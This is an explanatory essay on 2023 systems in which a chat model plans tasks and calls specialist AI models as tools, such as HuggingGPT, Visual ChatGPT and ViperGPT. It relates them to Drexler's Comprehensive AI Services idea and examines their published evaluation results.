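# Language models that plan tasks and call specialist AI models as tools

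## Specialist models, chat models and the idea of AI services

In 2023 several research groups used a chat model to direct other AI models. A user typed a request, the chat model broke it into smaller tasks, other models carried out those tasks, and the chat model wrote up the results. In the best known of these systems, *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia connected ChatGPT to a large public library of AI models.

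In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general machine intelligence could take the form of many limited services working together, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. He called this idea Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The 2023 systems look much like it, but people disagree about how deep the resemblance goes. Following that disagreement requires a few terms, most of which one small request can illustrate.

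### Describing a photo aloud

Suppose someone has a photo and wants to hear a description of it. One model can turn the picture into a sentence, and another can turn the sentence into speech. Each is a specialist model, meaning a model built or tuned for one kind of task. Good ones existed by early 2023. For example, BLIP could describe an image, and Stable Diffusion could generate an image from a description.

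The trouble with specialists was that they were rigid. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, which describes another Microsoft system of the same month, complained that each one took a fixed kind of input and gave a fixed kind of output, in a single round. A model that only writes captions has no way to handle a follow-up like "shorter, and mention the dog". (Wu and colleagues call their specialists "visual foundation models", which is confusing, because "foundation model" more often means the opposite kind of thing.)

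The opposite kind is the general model, which is trained on broad data and handles many kinds of task. ChatGPT could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and it could handle the follow-up about the dog. The line between general and specialist is blurry, since developers often make a specialist by training a general model further on one job. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 look back at his report, Drexler wrote, "Generality facilitates specialization."

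The ChatGPT of early 2023 had learned from text and could only read and write text, so it could not look at a photo. Asked about one, it might well have produced a fluent description of something it had no access to. Wu and colleagues worried about this enough to write an instruction into their system telling the model to use tools "rather than imagination". ChatGPT also could not turn the words it wrote into speech.

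Wu and colleagues left ChatGPT as it was and connected 22 existing visual models to it. They had considered training one model on text, images and audio together, but that would have taken a great deal of data and computing power, and they doubted that it made sense to train a new model each time someone wanted to add video or voice. ChatGPT never received the images themselves. Instead, the software saved each upload under a unique filename, which ChatGPT passed to models that could open the file. Other researchers were already building single models, such as Flamingo and Kosmos-1, that processed images and text together.

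Shen and colleagues had two further reasons for bringing in other models, both unrelated to sight or hearing. Many real requests need several models working in the right order, which a chat model could not arrange by itself, and on some hard tasks a chat model does worse than a model tuned for that task. The lack of vision is less of a reason now, because current general models accept images. A developer using OpenAI's models, for example, can return a picture to the model as the result of a tool call. It is harder to say whether tuned specialists still beat general models, and on which tasks.

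### Finding a model and calling it

People who want a captioning model usually get one from a model hub rather than build it. A model hub is a public library of models that people can download or call over the internet, with a written description of each. HuggingGPT is named after the hub run by the company Hugging Face, which holds over three million models according to the company's *Hub documentation*. A model there can come with a "model card", a page of notes on its limitations and biases, plus labels for its task and languages and sometimes its test results.

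The descriptions matter because they are written in words, which a text-only chat model can handle. Given the descriptions of a dozen models in its prompt, a chat model can pick one to caption the photo and another to produce speech, without having been trained to use either. Shen and colleagues built their system on that observation.

Picking a model does not run it. For that there is the tool call, a structured request by a language model for outside software, or another model, to run with given inputs. For the photo, a tool call might consist of the name of a captioning tool and the name of the image file. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks the exchange into five steps:

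1. The developer's application sends the model a request, along with a list of the tools available.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the tool with the inputs in the call.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model gives its final answer, or makes another tool call.

In the photo example there is another call. Once the caption comes back, the model calls the speech tool with the caption as input.

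The language model only produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads that text and runs the tool. That software may belong to the developer or to the company that supplies the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* documentation separates tools that run in the customer's own application from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's machines. Developers can also limit the model's choice of tools. OpenAI's settings let them forbid tool calls, force a particular one, or restrict the model to part of the list.

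Most tools are not AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the standard teaching example, a function that looks up the weather. But a tool can be another model, and it doesn't have to be a specialist. Anthropic offers a tool that lets a fast model consult a more capable one partway through an answer. The research systems of early 2023 came before these packaged features. Their builders got a similar effect by describing the request format in the prompt and writing code to extract the request from the reply, which worked when the chat model followed the format.

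The controller, which many papers call the "orchestrator", is the language model that plans the work, calls the other models and combines their outputs. Its task plan lists the subtasks with their inputs and dependencies. The plan for the photo has two subtasks, captioning and speech, and speech can start only after the caption is ready.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler wrote his report between December 2016 and November 2018 as a series of shared documents, largely in reply to arguments among people who worried about AI safety. Much of that discussion, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described an advanced AI as a rational agent, a system that works out which actions would best achieve its goals and takes them. Drexler thought this picture was modelled too closely on human minds. He proposed to start from what people could already observe, which was that AI systems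 come out of research and development and perform tasks for somebody.

A system of that sort is an AI service. In a summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) wrote that a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler's favorite example was translation, where a system takes in text, returns it in another language and stops. A superb translation system might need to draw on history, chemistry and a subtle understanding of human motives, but it would still only translate. The photo captioner is a simpler example. It takes one image, returns one sentence and stops.

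The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts AI services with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The contrast matters because, according to a well-known argument, staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding interference will help a system achieve almost any goal that has no natural end. They don't help a system whose task finishes with the next sentence. Drexler argued that this holds however capable the system is, so very high intelligence does not by itself produce the dangerous sort of agent.

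Drexler argued that a collection of narrow services can have general intelligence because one of the services is to make new ones. As Shah explains it, when no existing service covers a task, this service can train a new system for it or combine existing ones. The collection can then handle any task, even though no single service can. In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He applied the same reasoning to AI research, which is also a set of tasks. AI systems could take over more and more of those tasks and speed up AI development without any one system rewriting itself.

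Drexler's account of CAIS includes agents, which his abstract describes as "a class of service-providing products". He admitted in the talk that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent, but he was inclined to use the word for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, and it is also a service because it takes someone to an address and then the trip is done. Drexler denied that progress in AI must run through a single agent with broad goals, or that such an agent would add much value once people had the services. He did allow that services could combine, by design or by accident, into something that behaves like such an agent, and he counted the accidental case as a real concern.

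In his report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler thought developers were already building AI services and should continue because this looked safer. A later system can therefore be built the way CAIS describes and still lack the safety he hoped this design would bring.

### Static and dynamic matching

A system with many services needs a way to match each task to a service. Drexler pointed out that the developer can do this in advance, which is called static matching, or the system can do it while running, which is called dynamic matching.

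A phone app that sends every photo to the same captioning model and every caption to the same speech model uses static matching. So did the voice feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2023. The trade site Voicebot reported in *ChatGPT Voice* (2023) that OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed what the user said and a separate text-to-speech model voiced the reply. The chat model ran between them, so every spoken question went through the same three models, whether it was about dinner or tax law.

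Suppose the owner of the photo asks how many dogs are in it and wants the answer spoken in French. The one-button app can't do this, because nobody built it to count or to use French. A system with a controller can replace the captioner in its plan with an object detector and a translator, and keep the speech step. Other requests may produce chains of models that no developer specified in advance.

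Drexler expected real systems to use both kinds of matching. The dynamic kind he sketched was closer to a lookup, which would represent tasks and services as points in a mathematical space and send each task to a nearby service. In HuggingGPT, a language model instead reads the request, draws up the plan and picks the specialist models.

### What the controller changes

The captioner and the speech model are plainly services in Drexler's sense, but the controller is harder to classify. It looks bounded because it handles one request and then stops, yet it also makes a plan and directs other systems toward a goal, which sounds like Drexler's own rough test for an agent. This arrangement may not last. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but that language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many different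 ones. If a general model can describe the photo aloud by itself, this particular request doesn't need a controller to coordinate other models.

There are three views of systems in which a model arranges the services. The first is that systems like HuggingGPT are the composition of services Drexler had in mind in CAIS, and that coordinating other services is itself a service. The second is that a model which plans the work and chooses the tools turns the whole collection into an agent, however limited each part may be. The third, toward which Shah already leaned in 2019, is that specialists are a stopgap, and that a single unified system will do most of their work better once somebody can build it.

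## How HuggingGPT plans a task, picks models and merges their results

HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages: planning, choosing models, running them and writing the answer. ChatGPT is the controller and does everything except run the models. It got no extra training for this, so most of the design consists of prompts. Shen and colleagues presented the system at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. They had connected it to more than 400 models covering 24 types of task, from translation and object detection to making short videos.

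One example in the HuggingGPT paper uses all four stages. A user uploads a photo of a boy and asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, and a spoken description of the new picture.

### Writing the plan

The planning prompt contains a template for tasks, the list of allowed task types, a few worked examples and the chat so far. If ChatGPT can't turn a request into tasks, its instructions are to return an empty plan. Otherwise it writes a list of tasks, each with four fields:

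- `task` is the type of task, which must come from the list.
- `id` is a number that other tasks can use to refer to this one.
- `dep` gives the ids of earlier tasks whose outputs this one needs, or −1 if it needs none.
- `args` holds the inputs, which can be text, images, audio or video.

The inputs cause a small problem. When ChatGPT writes the plan, the picture of the girl doesn't exist yet, so there is no filename to give the captioning model. Shen and colleagues got around this with a placeholder, the word "resource" followed by the id of the task that will produce the missing input. If the photo's filename is boy.jpg, a plan for the pose request in this format looks like this:

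| task | id | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| pose-detection | 0 | −1 | image: boy.jpg |
| pose-text-to-image | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl is reading a book"; image: resource-0 |
| image-to-text | 2 | 1 | image: resource-1 |
| text-to-speech | 3 | 2 | text: resource-2 |

Task 0 takes the photo of the boy and returns his pose, roughly a stick figure. Task 1 uses the pose and the description of the girl to draw the new picture. Task 2 writes a caption for that picture, and task 3 reads the caption aloud.

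Each model gets only what the plan passes to it. The drawing model never receives the photo, so the boy's face and the room behind him have no effect on the new picture. The speech model receives only a caption, so if the captioning model leaves out the book, the user won't hear about it.

Each worked example in the prompt pairs a request with the plan Shen and colleagues wanted, mostly to show how tasks depend on one another. In one example, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The plan calls for captioning, classification, object detection and visual question answering. All four tasks use the same picture, and none needs another's output.

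This teaches ChatGPT to unpack vague requests. When a user asked for as much detail as possible about a photo of dogs, ChatGPT planned five separate tasks, including one to mark which parts of the image were dog, grass and tree. This may also teach ChatGPT to plan unnecessary tasks. In one published version of the prompt, the example about counting objects in a picture includes a captioning task that isn't necessary for the count. In a published conversation, a user wanted only an outline drawing of a photo, and ChatGPT planned a caption as well.

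An unneeded caption wastes a little time, but other planning mistakes matter more and can be hard to spot because the plan still looks fine. In the same conversation, the user next asked for a new picture based on the outline drawing. ChatGPT could find the drawing's file path in the chat log, but the plan, as printed, passes the original photo to the image generator instead. The generator accepted the photo and produced a picture. Shen and colleagues present this conversation as evidence that the system keeps track of earlier turns, and it does keep the right subject, though it uses the wrong file.

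ChatGPT writes the whole plan in one reply, before any model has run. Several other systems of 2023 had the language model plan one step at a time, using each result to plan the next. In their appendix, Shen and colleagues argue that planning step by step takes many more calls to the language model, and that one bad step can send the system into an endless loop. They say planning everything at once takes a single call but can't guarantee that every step is correct or that the plan is the best one available. The plan also rests on guesses about results that don't exist yet. If the pose detector finds nobody in the photo, HuggingGPT has no stage at which ChatGPT writes a different plan.

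### Choosing a model for each task

The plan names types of task, and the hub may hold a great many models of each type. Shen and colleagues turn the choice into a multiple-choice question for ChatGPT, after software has cut down the options:

1. The software keeps only the models whose task type matches the task in the plan.
2. It ranks them by how many times people have downloaded them.
3. It puts the top few, a number the paper calls K, into a prompt with their names, metadata and descriptions.
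4. ChatGPT returns the name of one model and a reason for the choice.

HuggingGPT shortens the list of candidate models because a prompt can hold only so much text. Ranking the models by downloads is a convenient way to do this, but Shen and colleagues say only that download counts reflect a model's quality to some extent.

The reasons ChatGPT gives for its choices vary in quality. It picked one object detector partly because the detector had the most downloads, a measure the software had already used. It picked a speech model because the model was the newest on the list. For video generation, it had only one candidate.

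*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) compared download rank with performance for the 500 most downloaded sentiment models on Hugging Face. Sentiment models label a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. For models used as downloaded, which is how HuggingGPT uses them, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 depending on the test data. One model ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on a set of tweets.

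That model was built for German and the tweets are in English, so the example is slightly unfair, but it shows why the last step is useful. Ranking by download count alone would have put the model near the top, while a controller that reads its description can rule it out.

Choosing a model by its description works only if the description is good. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and that about 88% of developers overstated their model's performance. Ranking by downloads helps a little, indirectly, because it favors popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a comparison of 66,909 models on the hub, reports that these tend to have longer model cards with more code examples.

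HuggingGPT's ranking by downloads can exclude models that are much better than the ones it keeps. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 variants of popular language models. Among versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the popular ones reached 83.2% on a set of math problems, while a rarely downloaded one reached 96.0% and cost no more to run. HuggingGPT would drop a model like that before passing its description to ChatGPT. The description probably wouldn't have helped, because over 90% of these overlooked models had no performance information relevant to their strengths.

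I wouldn't conclude from this that downloads are a bad rule, though.

Most uploaded models are poor or broken, as Kahana and colleagues also found, and choosing popular ones filters these out. On a broad mix of test questions, a Llama variant picked at random scored 60.1% on average, the best official version scored 71.3%, and the best variant overall scored 74.7%. Choosing the popular model captured most of the available gain in general ability but missed much more on a particular skill such as math. Finding the better models required running them, and Kahana and colleagues' proposed method needs about 50 test questions per model. HuggingGPT has no such testing step. All of these tests used text models, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the image and audio models that make up much of HuggingGPT's library.

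In one of the HuggingGPT paper's own examples, ChatGPT chose an unsuitable model. A user supplied three pictures and asked how many zebras were in them. ChatGPT sensibly used a captioning model and an object detector, but then ran a sentiment model on the results "to confirm the presence of zebras". A sentiment model classifies the emotional tone of text and can't count zebras, yet the final answer still cites it as confirmation that there were four.

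The filter by task type couldn't prevent this, because sentiment models share the type "text classification" with models that sort text by topic or detect spam. The first candidate Shen and colleagues list for that type is a sentiment model, so one was likely to be picked once the plan called for text classification.

In Drexler's terms, HuggingGPT mixes static and dynamic matching. Its developers fixed the list of task types in advance, but it makes the plan and chooses the models only after a request comes in. Another captioning model needs only a description, while a new type of task has to be added to the list in the planning prompt.

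### Running the models and writing the answer

Once every task has a model, ordinary software runs the tasks. It starts any task that isn't waiting for another. When a task finishes, the software replaces the matching placeholder with the real output. In the pose example, it replaces "resource-0" with the stick figure from the pose detector, and the drawing model can then start.

The four tasks in that example form a chain, so they have to run one at a time. In another of the paper's examples, a user wanted a picture that combined the pose from one photo with a description of a second. Pose detection and captioning don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, but the drawing model can't start until both finish.

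HuggingGPT runs some models on Hugging Face's machines and others on local ones. Shen and colleagues would have preferred to use only Hugging Face's machines, but not every model was available there, and some were slow. They ran common or slow models locally, and the software tries the local copy first.

In the last stage, ChatGPT gets a prompt containing the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and all the results. Many of the results are structured data. For example, an object detector returns coordinates for a box around each object, with a label and a probability, and a question-answering model returns several possible answers with scores. ChatGPT has instructions to answer the request first, then explain which models it used and what they returned, and to give the full path of any file. If there are no results, it should tell the user that it couldn't do the task.

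Merging the results takes judgment because the specialist models can disagree. In the example about an animal and what it was doing, the image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 89%, but the captioning model returned "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock". The question-answering model scored "sitting" at 83% and "laying down" at 74%.

ChatGPT answered that the animal was a tiger and that it was lying down. Choosing the classifier's result over the caption was sensible, since a program that pasted the results together would have reported both a tiger and a zebra. But ChatGPT didn't mention the disagreement, or that "sitting" had the higher score. It also gave 77.8% confidence that the tiger was lying down, a number that appears nowhere in the printed results, and referred to a picture with a box drawn on it, although the plan included no object detector. A user who read only the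 answer couldn't tell which parts came from a specialist model and which ChatGPT made up.

### How often it worked

Shen and colleagues chose those examples themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often HuggingGPT fails. Two sets of tests measure that, one on planning alone and one on whole requests. Both tested 2023 models, and researchers have since measured planning with newer ones.

In the largest planning test, GPT-4 wrote the answers that were counted as correct. On requests that needed only one task, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, matched GPT-4's answer 52.62% of the time. This measures agreement with GPT-4, which also makes mistakes, so GPT-3.5's true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, the agreement is low for the easiest kind of request, where the controller has to pick one item from a list.

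For harder requests, people wrote the labels, but only for 46 of them. Some needed a sequential plan, in which each task feeds the next, and others needed a graph, in which tasks branch or join. GPT-4 got 41.36% of the sequential plans and 58.33% of the graph plans right. Graphs are more complicated, but if the requests split about evenly, there were only around 23 of each kind, and the 17-point gap could easily be chance. GPT-4 was the strongest controller tested, yet it often failed to produce the plan that a person would have written. Some of the plans marked wrong may still have been good enough, since there is often more than one reasonable way to do a job.

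The test of whole requests is more informative, because people judged whether the system had done what the user wanted. It covered 130 requests and compared three controllers:

| Controller | Requests resolved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.08% |
| Vicuna-13b | 15.64% |
| Alpaca-13b | 6.92% |

Vicuna and Alpaca were small open models that researchers made by further training Meta's LLaMA. GPT-3.5 performed far better than either. Specialist models are evidently not much use without a controller that can plan, and in early 2023 few models could plan even moderately well.

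The same test has figures for the separate stages. With GPT-3.5 in charge, 91.22% of plans and 93.89% of model choices passed. Those are high numbers next to a success rate of 63.08%. Suppose that failures at the two stages are independent, so that a bad plan makes a bad choice of model neither more nor less likely. Then the share of requests that pass both is

0.9122 × 0.9389 ≈ 0.856,

or about 86%. On this reading, some 23 requests in every 100 got through planning and selection and then failed later, while the models were running or when ChatGPT wrote the answer. It would be natural to conclude that the later stages were the weak point.

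The definitions in the appendix undercut that conclusion. A plan or a choice of model "passes" if it can run, whether or not it does what the user wanted. The sentiment model in the zebra example would pass, since it accepts a caption and returns a label. Shen and colleagues have a separate measure, which they call rationality, for whether a plan or a choice fits the request. GPT-3.5 scored 78.47% on it for planning and 84.29% for selection. Under the same assumption of independence,

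0.7847 × 0.8429 ≈ 0.661,

or about 66%, which is only 3 points above the actual success rate. So most failures probably began with a plan or a choice of model that ran without trouble and didn't fit the request.

The calculation assumes that bad plans and bad model choices occur independently, which is a strong assumption, because a confusing request might well lead to both. If every request with an unsuitable model also had an unsuitable plan, 78% of requests would have been fine at both stages, and about 15% of all requests would have failed later. The calculation also treats both percentages as shares of the same 130 requests.

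A weaker conclusion holds even if failures at the two stages were not independent. At most 8.78% of requests failed at the first stage and 6.11% at the second, so at least 85% had a plan and models that could run, even if no request failed at both stages. Only 63% succeeded. At least 22% of requests therefore failed despite having a runnable plan and models, and these make up more than half of all failures. Network faults could account for some of them, but the software would not have distinguished the rest from successful requests.

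### Known limits and missing comparisons

Shen and colleagues list four limitations. The first is that planning depends heavily on the language model, which may produce an unworkable or needlessly roundabout plan. They add in the appendix that planning gets harder as the range of tasks grows, though they don't measure this. HuggingGPT's main attraction is that people can keep adding to it, but if they're right, each new type of task also makes planning harder.

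HuggingGPT's design also limits its speed. Planning, model selection and the final answer each need at least one call to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT chooses a model separately for each task, the pose request takes six calls: one for the plan, four for the models and one for the answer. The four specialist models add their own running time, and they can't run in parallel because each task needs the previous one's output.

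Prompt length is also limited, so the software shows ChatGPT only a handful of models and includes the chat log only at the planning stage. Longer prompts would ease this limit but not remove it, because no prompt will hold a description of every model on Hugging Face. Something has to narrow the list before ChatGPT chooses.

The last limitation is instability, which has two sources. ChatGPT sometimes ignored the required format, and the software then couldn't read its plan. Shen and colleagues minimized the randomness in its replies and made the symbols required by the format more likely, but some replies were still wrong. The specialist models could also fail to return anything because of a slow network or a fault on Hugging Face's side.

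A more basic gap is that the paper, including its appendix, reports no test of HuggingGPT against another way of doing the same job. Its tests only compare one controller with another. In the appendix, Shen and colleagues write that their four-stage design has a higher success rate than the looser autonomous agents of that spring, such as AutoGPT, but they report no test comparing them.

A small program could handle the pose request by running the same four models in a fixed order. Because it wouldn't have to plan or choose models, it would avoid the mistakes that probably caused most of HuggingGPT's failures. But it couldn't handle a different kind of request, such as a question about a tiger. Whether a controller is worth having depends on how varied the requests are and how much reliability people will give up to have one system handle them all.

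The other comparison is with a single general model. In early 2023, no widely available model could have handled the pose request alone. But nine of the 24 task types involve only text or tables, and ChatGPT could already do several of them. Shen and colleagues list T5-base, a small model from 2019, among the candidates for translation. Their candidates for text generation include GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT from the same year. They could easily have let ChatGPT do the translating and writing directly and checked whether the answers got better or worse.

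## Other systems of 2023: step-by-step calls, generated programs and API catalogues

HuggingGPT's controller records its decisions in a form with one row per task. In other systems, the controller calls one tool at a time, writes a program, or picks tools from a catalogue. The method affects how much information the controller has about a picture before it fixes its plan, and whether it can recover from a specialist model's mistake.

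The basic idea predates ChatGPT. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a router sends each request to a specialist, such as a calculator or a database, or to a general language model if no specialist fits. After training on one-digit additions alone, the router passed nine-digit additions to the calculator without error, while GPT-3 without a calculator got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. The systems described below skip this training and instead put descriptions or examples of the tools in a ready-made language model's prompt.

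A user could give any of these systems a photo of two children and eight muffins and ask how many muffins each child can have if they share fairly. Answering requires counting the children and the muffins, then dividing. The controllers worked only with text, so they needed other models to do the counting.

### One call at a time

In Visual ChatGPT, the software adds a few lines to the user's message, ending with the question "Do I need to use a tool?" ChatGPT then either names a tool and its input or writes the final answer. If it names a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text and prompts ChatGPT again.

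For the muffins, the obvious tool is the one that answers questions about an image. Wu and colleagues use counting cats as an example in its description. ChatGPT would query the tool for the number of muffins and get 8, query it again for the number of children and get 2, then do the division itself. When a tool produces a new picture, ChatGPT gets a filename that records the operation and the source file. That should make it harder to pass on the wrong file, as HuggingGPT did with its outline drawing.

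Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MM-REACT*, built a similar system, also at Microsoft, but mainly for understanding pictures rather than making and editing them. ChatGPT calls a tool by writing the watchword "Assistant," followed by a request and a file path, and the software then selects which specialist to run. An object detector returns a text list of each object's name and the coordinates of a box around it, so ChatGPT would have to count the muffins in the list.

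If the detector misses one of the children, ChatGPT gets a list with eight muffins and one child, which is odd for a question about sharing. Its later steps aren't fixed yet, so it can call a captioning model to check, and a caption that mentions two children would reveal the mistake. But nothing requires it to check, and a wrong count often looks as plausible as a right one. Wu and colleagues wanted a component that would compare results with the user's request, but they left it for future work and expected it to slow the system considerably.

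Working this way also fills up the prompt. The version of ChatGPT in MM-REACT could handle 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The descriptions of the specialists, the examples, the conversation and every result so far all had to fit within that limit, so Yang and colleagues could connect only so many specialists.

### Writing a program

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, had the language model write out all the steps in advance, as a short program. They gave GPT-3 some instructions paired with programs that carry them out, and GPT-3 wrote a program for each new instruction in the same format, with no information about what was in the image. In their system, VisProg, a program for the muffins might look like this:

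```
BOX0 = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='muffin')
NUM0 = Count(bbox=BOX0)
BOX1 = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='child')
NUM1 = Count(bbox=BOX1)
RESULT = Eval("{NUM0} // {NUM1}")
```

`Loc` calls a model that finds objects, `Count` counts the boxes it returns, and `Eval` does the arithmetic. Ordinary software runs the lines in order and saves each output under the name on the left.

The muffin question comes from *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a Columbia University system that uses ordinary Python instead of a special format. Its controller, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, received the question and a specification of the available functions, which gave their inputs, outputs and some examples, but not their code. The program Codex wrote found the muffins and the children, divided the number of muffins by the number of children and returned 4.

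Python also has loops and conditions, so a program can respond to results that Codex never receives. When a user asked for the non-alcoholic drink in a photo, Codex wrote a loop that identifies each drink, queries GPT-3 about whether it contains alcohol, and returns the first one that doesn't. HuggingGPT's task list can't express "if this one doesn't fit, try the next". Codex still has to write code for each possibility in advance.

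No model checks the muffin program's intermediate results and changes the program in response. If the detector misses one of the two children, the program returns 8. If it misses both, the program as printed crashes because it divides by zero, though Surís and colleagues had removed the error handling from their printed examples to make them easier to read. With nine muffins and both children detected, the answer would still be 4, because this kind of division drops the remainder.

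The main advantage of a program, though, is that a person can inspect its intermediate results. Each one has a name, so anyone who checks the count of children will quickly find the mistake. Gupta and Kembhavi tested how much this helps by using VisProg's display of each step's input and output to reword instructions that had gone wrong, for example by changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". On a task of labeling people and objects in photos, the score rose from 63.7 to 75.7 on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and wrong labels. They reworded the same instructions they were scoring, so the gain shows that a person could fix many of the errors, but not that VisProg would do better on new requests.

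### Choosing from a catalogue

An API, or application programming interface, is a documented way for one program to use another. In *TaskMatrix.AI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), also at Microsoft, proposed connecting a general model to millions of APIs for office software, cloud services, robots, household devices and AI models. They described Visual ChatGPT as an initial version of the system.

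The proposed system narrows these down in stages. The general model first writes an outline in plain language, such as "count the muffins, count the children, divide" for the muffin example. A search component, the API selector, uses the outline to find suitable APIs. The general model then reads their documentation and writes code that calls them. The user can edit the outline, and the model can revise it if no API fits a step or if a result is unsatisfactory. In principle, this gives TaskMatrix.AI more ways to recover from a mistake than HuggingGPT has.

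In their most detailed demonstration, Liang and colleagues connected ChatGPT to PowerPoint and asked for a slide about each company on a list, which took about 25 API calls. They left out the selector because PowerPoint needed only a few APIs, and the outline because ChatGPT could manage without one. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about whether the system would work with a catalogue of millions of APIs.

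Without notes in the documentation on how to combine the functions, ChatGPT put text on a slide before selecting the box for it. When the researchers showed ChatGPT a wrong sequence of calls next to a correct one, it wrote five pieces of advice, and they judged the first two useful enough to add to the documentation. A correction like this can also help with later requests.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023) used a catalogue of only 13 modules in *Chameleon*, but they measured the results. The controller reads the question and the module descriptions, then lists which modules to run and in what order. Each module gets the question and the information that earlier modules have produced, so the controller doesn't specify inputs.

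Chameleon would probably fail on the muffin example because its catalogue has an image captioner and a model that reads text in images, but no object detector. A caption like "two children with a tray of muffins" doesn't say how many muffins there are, and no ordering of the modules would recover that number.

The controller chooses the whole sequence before the first module runs. For science questions, a valid sequence must end with a module that writes a solution, followed by one that extracts the answer from it. If a sequence doesn't end this way, the software discards it and runs only those two modules, so the language model answers without the other tools. This check catches badly formed plans but not poor captions.

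Seven of Chameleon's 13 modules are calls to an OpenAI language model, with prompts for jobs such as recalling background facts, finding the right rows in a table or writing a program. Much of the catalogue is therefore one general model doing different jobs, a pattern Drexler pointed out in 2023.

### How they scored

Wu's and Liang's teams published examples but no accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues didn't report any for MM-REACT either, because they knew of no suitable test. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) later made one, *MM-Vet*, which has 218 questions about images and uses GPT-4 as the grader. Six of the eight team members had also worked on MM-REACT.

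| System | Test | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-REACT with GPT-3.5 | MM-Vet | 27.9% | LLaVA-13B: 26.4% |
| VisProg | part of GQA, a set of multi-step questions about images | 50.5% | ViLT: 47.8% |
| ViperGPT | GQA | 48.1% | BLIP-2: 44.7% |
| Chameleon with GPT-4 | ScienceQA, a set of school science questions | 86.54% | GPT-4 without the extra tools: 83.99% |

All of these scores come from models that are long out of date, and the tests differ too much to rank the systems against each other. The comparisons with the baselines are still useful, especially for the two systems that write programs. VisProg calls ViLT to answer simple questions about an image, and ViperGPT calls BLIP-2, so each baseline shows how well the same model does when it gets the whole question at once.

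Breaking up the questions helped only slightly. VisProg's gain of 2.7 points required writing five programs for each question and taking a vote among their answers. With one program per question, written from randomly chosen examples, it scored 48.2%, barely better than ViLT alone. Wrong programs were the biggest source of VisProg's errors on GQA and affected 16% of the cases that Gupta and Kembhavi inspected.

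ViperGPT gained far more on RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes. It scored 72.0%, against 55.0% for GLIP, the detector it relies on. Surís and colleagues found that disabling the program's Python operations reduced performance on this test about as much as disabling the vision models.

LLaVA-13B, the baseline for MM-REACT, is a language model further trained to take in images directly. Their total scores differ by the equivalent of about three questions, and another small open model, LLaMA-Adapter v2, beat both with 31.4%. MM-REACT did much better than LLaVA-13B on questions that required math (26.2% against 7.7%) or reading text in the image (31.5% against 20.1%), but worse on questions that required recognizing what was in the picture (24.2% against 30.9%). This is roughly what one would expect from a controller that has a text reader and a math tool but receives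 only other models' descriptions of the picture.

Yu and colleagues also tested Transformers Agent, Hugging Face's own tool-calling system, which scored 13.4% even with GPT-4 as its controller.

Chameleon's gain came largely from questions with images, where accuracy rose from 71.49% to 77.64%. On questions with no image or accompanying text, it did slightly worse than GPT-4 without the extra tools.

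Models trained for a particular test did better still. The best one in Surís and colleagues' comparison scored 72.1% on GQA, and a model with only 738 million parameters reached 91.68% on ScienceQA. The composed systems could take on a new kind of question without new training, but in 2023 they were often less accurate than models trained for the task.

### What became of the three designs

Calling one tool at a time became a standard feature of commercial models. The exchange in OpenAI's function calling guide is essentially MM-REACT's loop, with a structured tool call in place of the watchword. The collection of vision specialists has fared less well. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes MM-REACT as competitive for its time, but lists its dependence on prompts, limited context and risk of passing on specialists' errors. Current general models can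 try the muffin question without a separate counting model. GPT-4V, an early general model of this kind, scored about 68% on MM-Vet, compared with 27.9% for MM-REACT using GPT-3.5, although GPT-4V also had a much stronger language model.

Research on generated programs has continued. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) keeps VisProg's prompts but uses DeepSeek-V3, a newer language model, to write the programs. It then trains the vision models that the programs call, whereas Gupta and Kembhavi trained no models. Training starts with programs that make one call to a vision model and works up to programs that make four. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) continues work on writing a separate program for each input and cites ViperGPT and PropTest, a 2024 method that adds automatic tests to visual programs.

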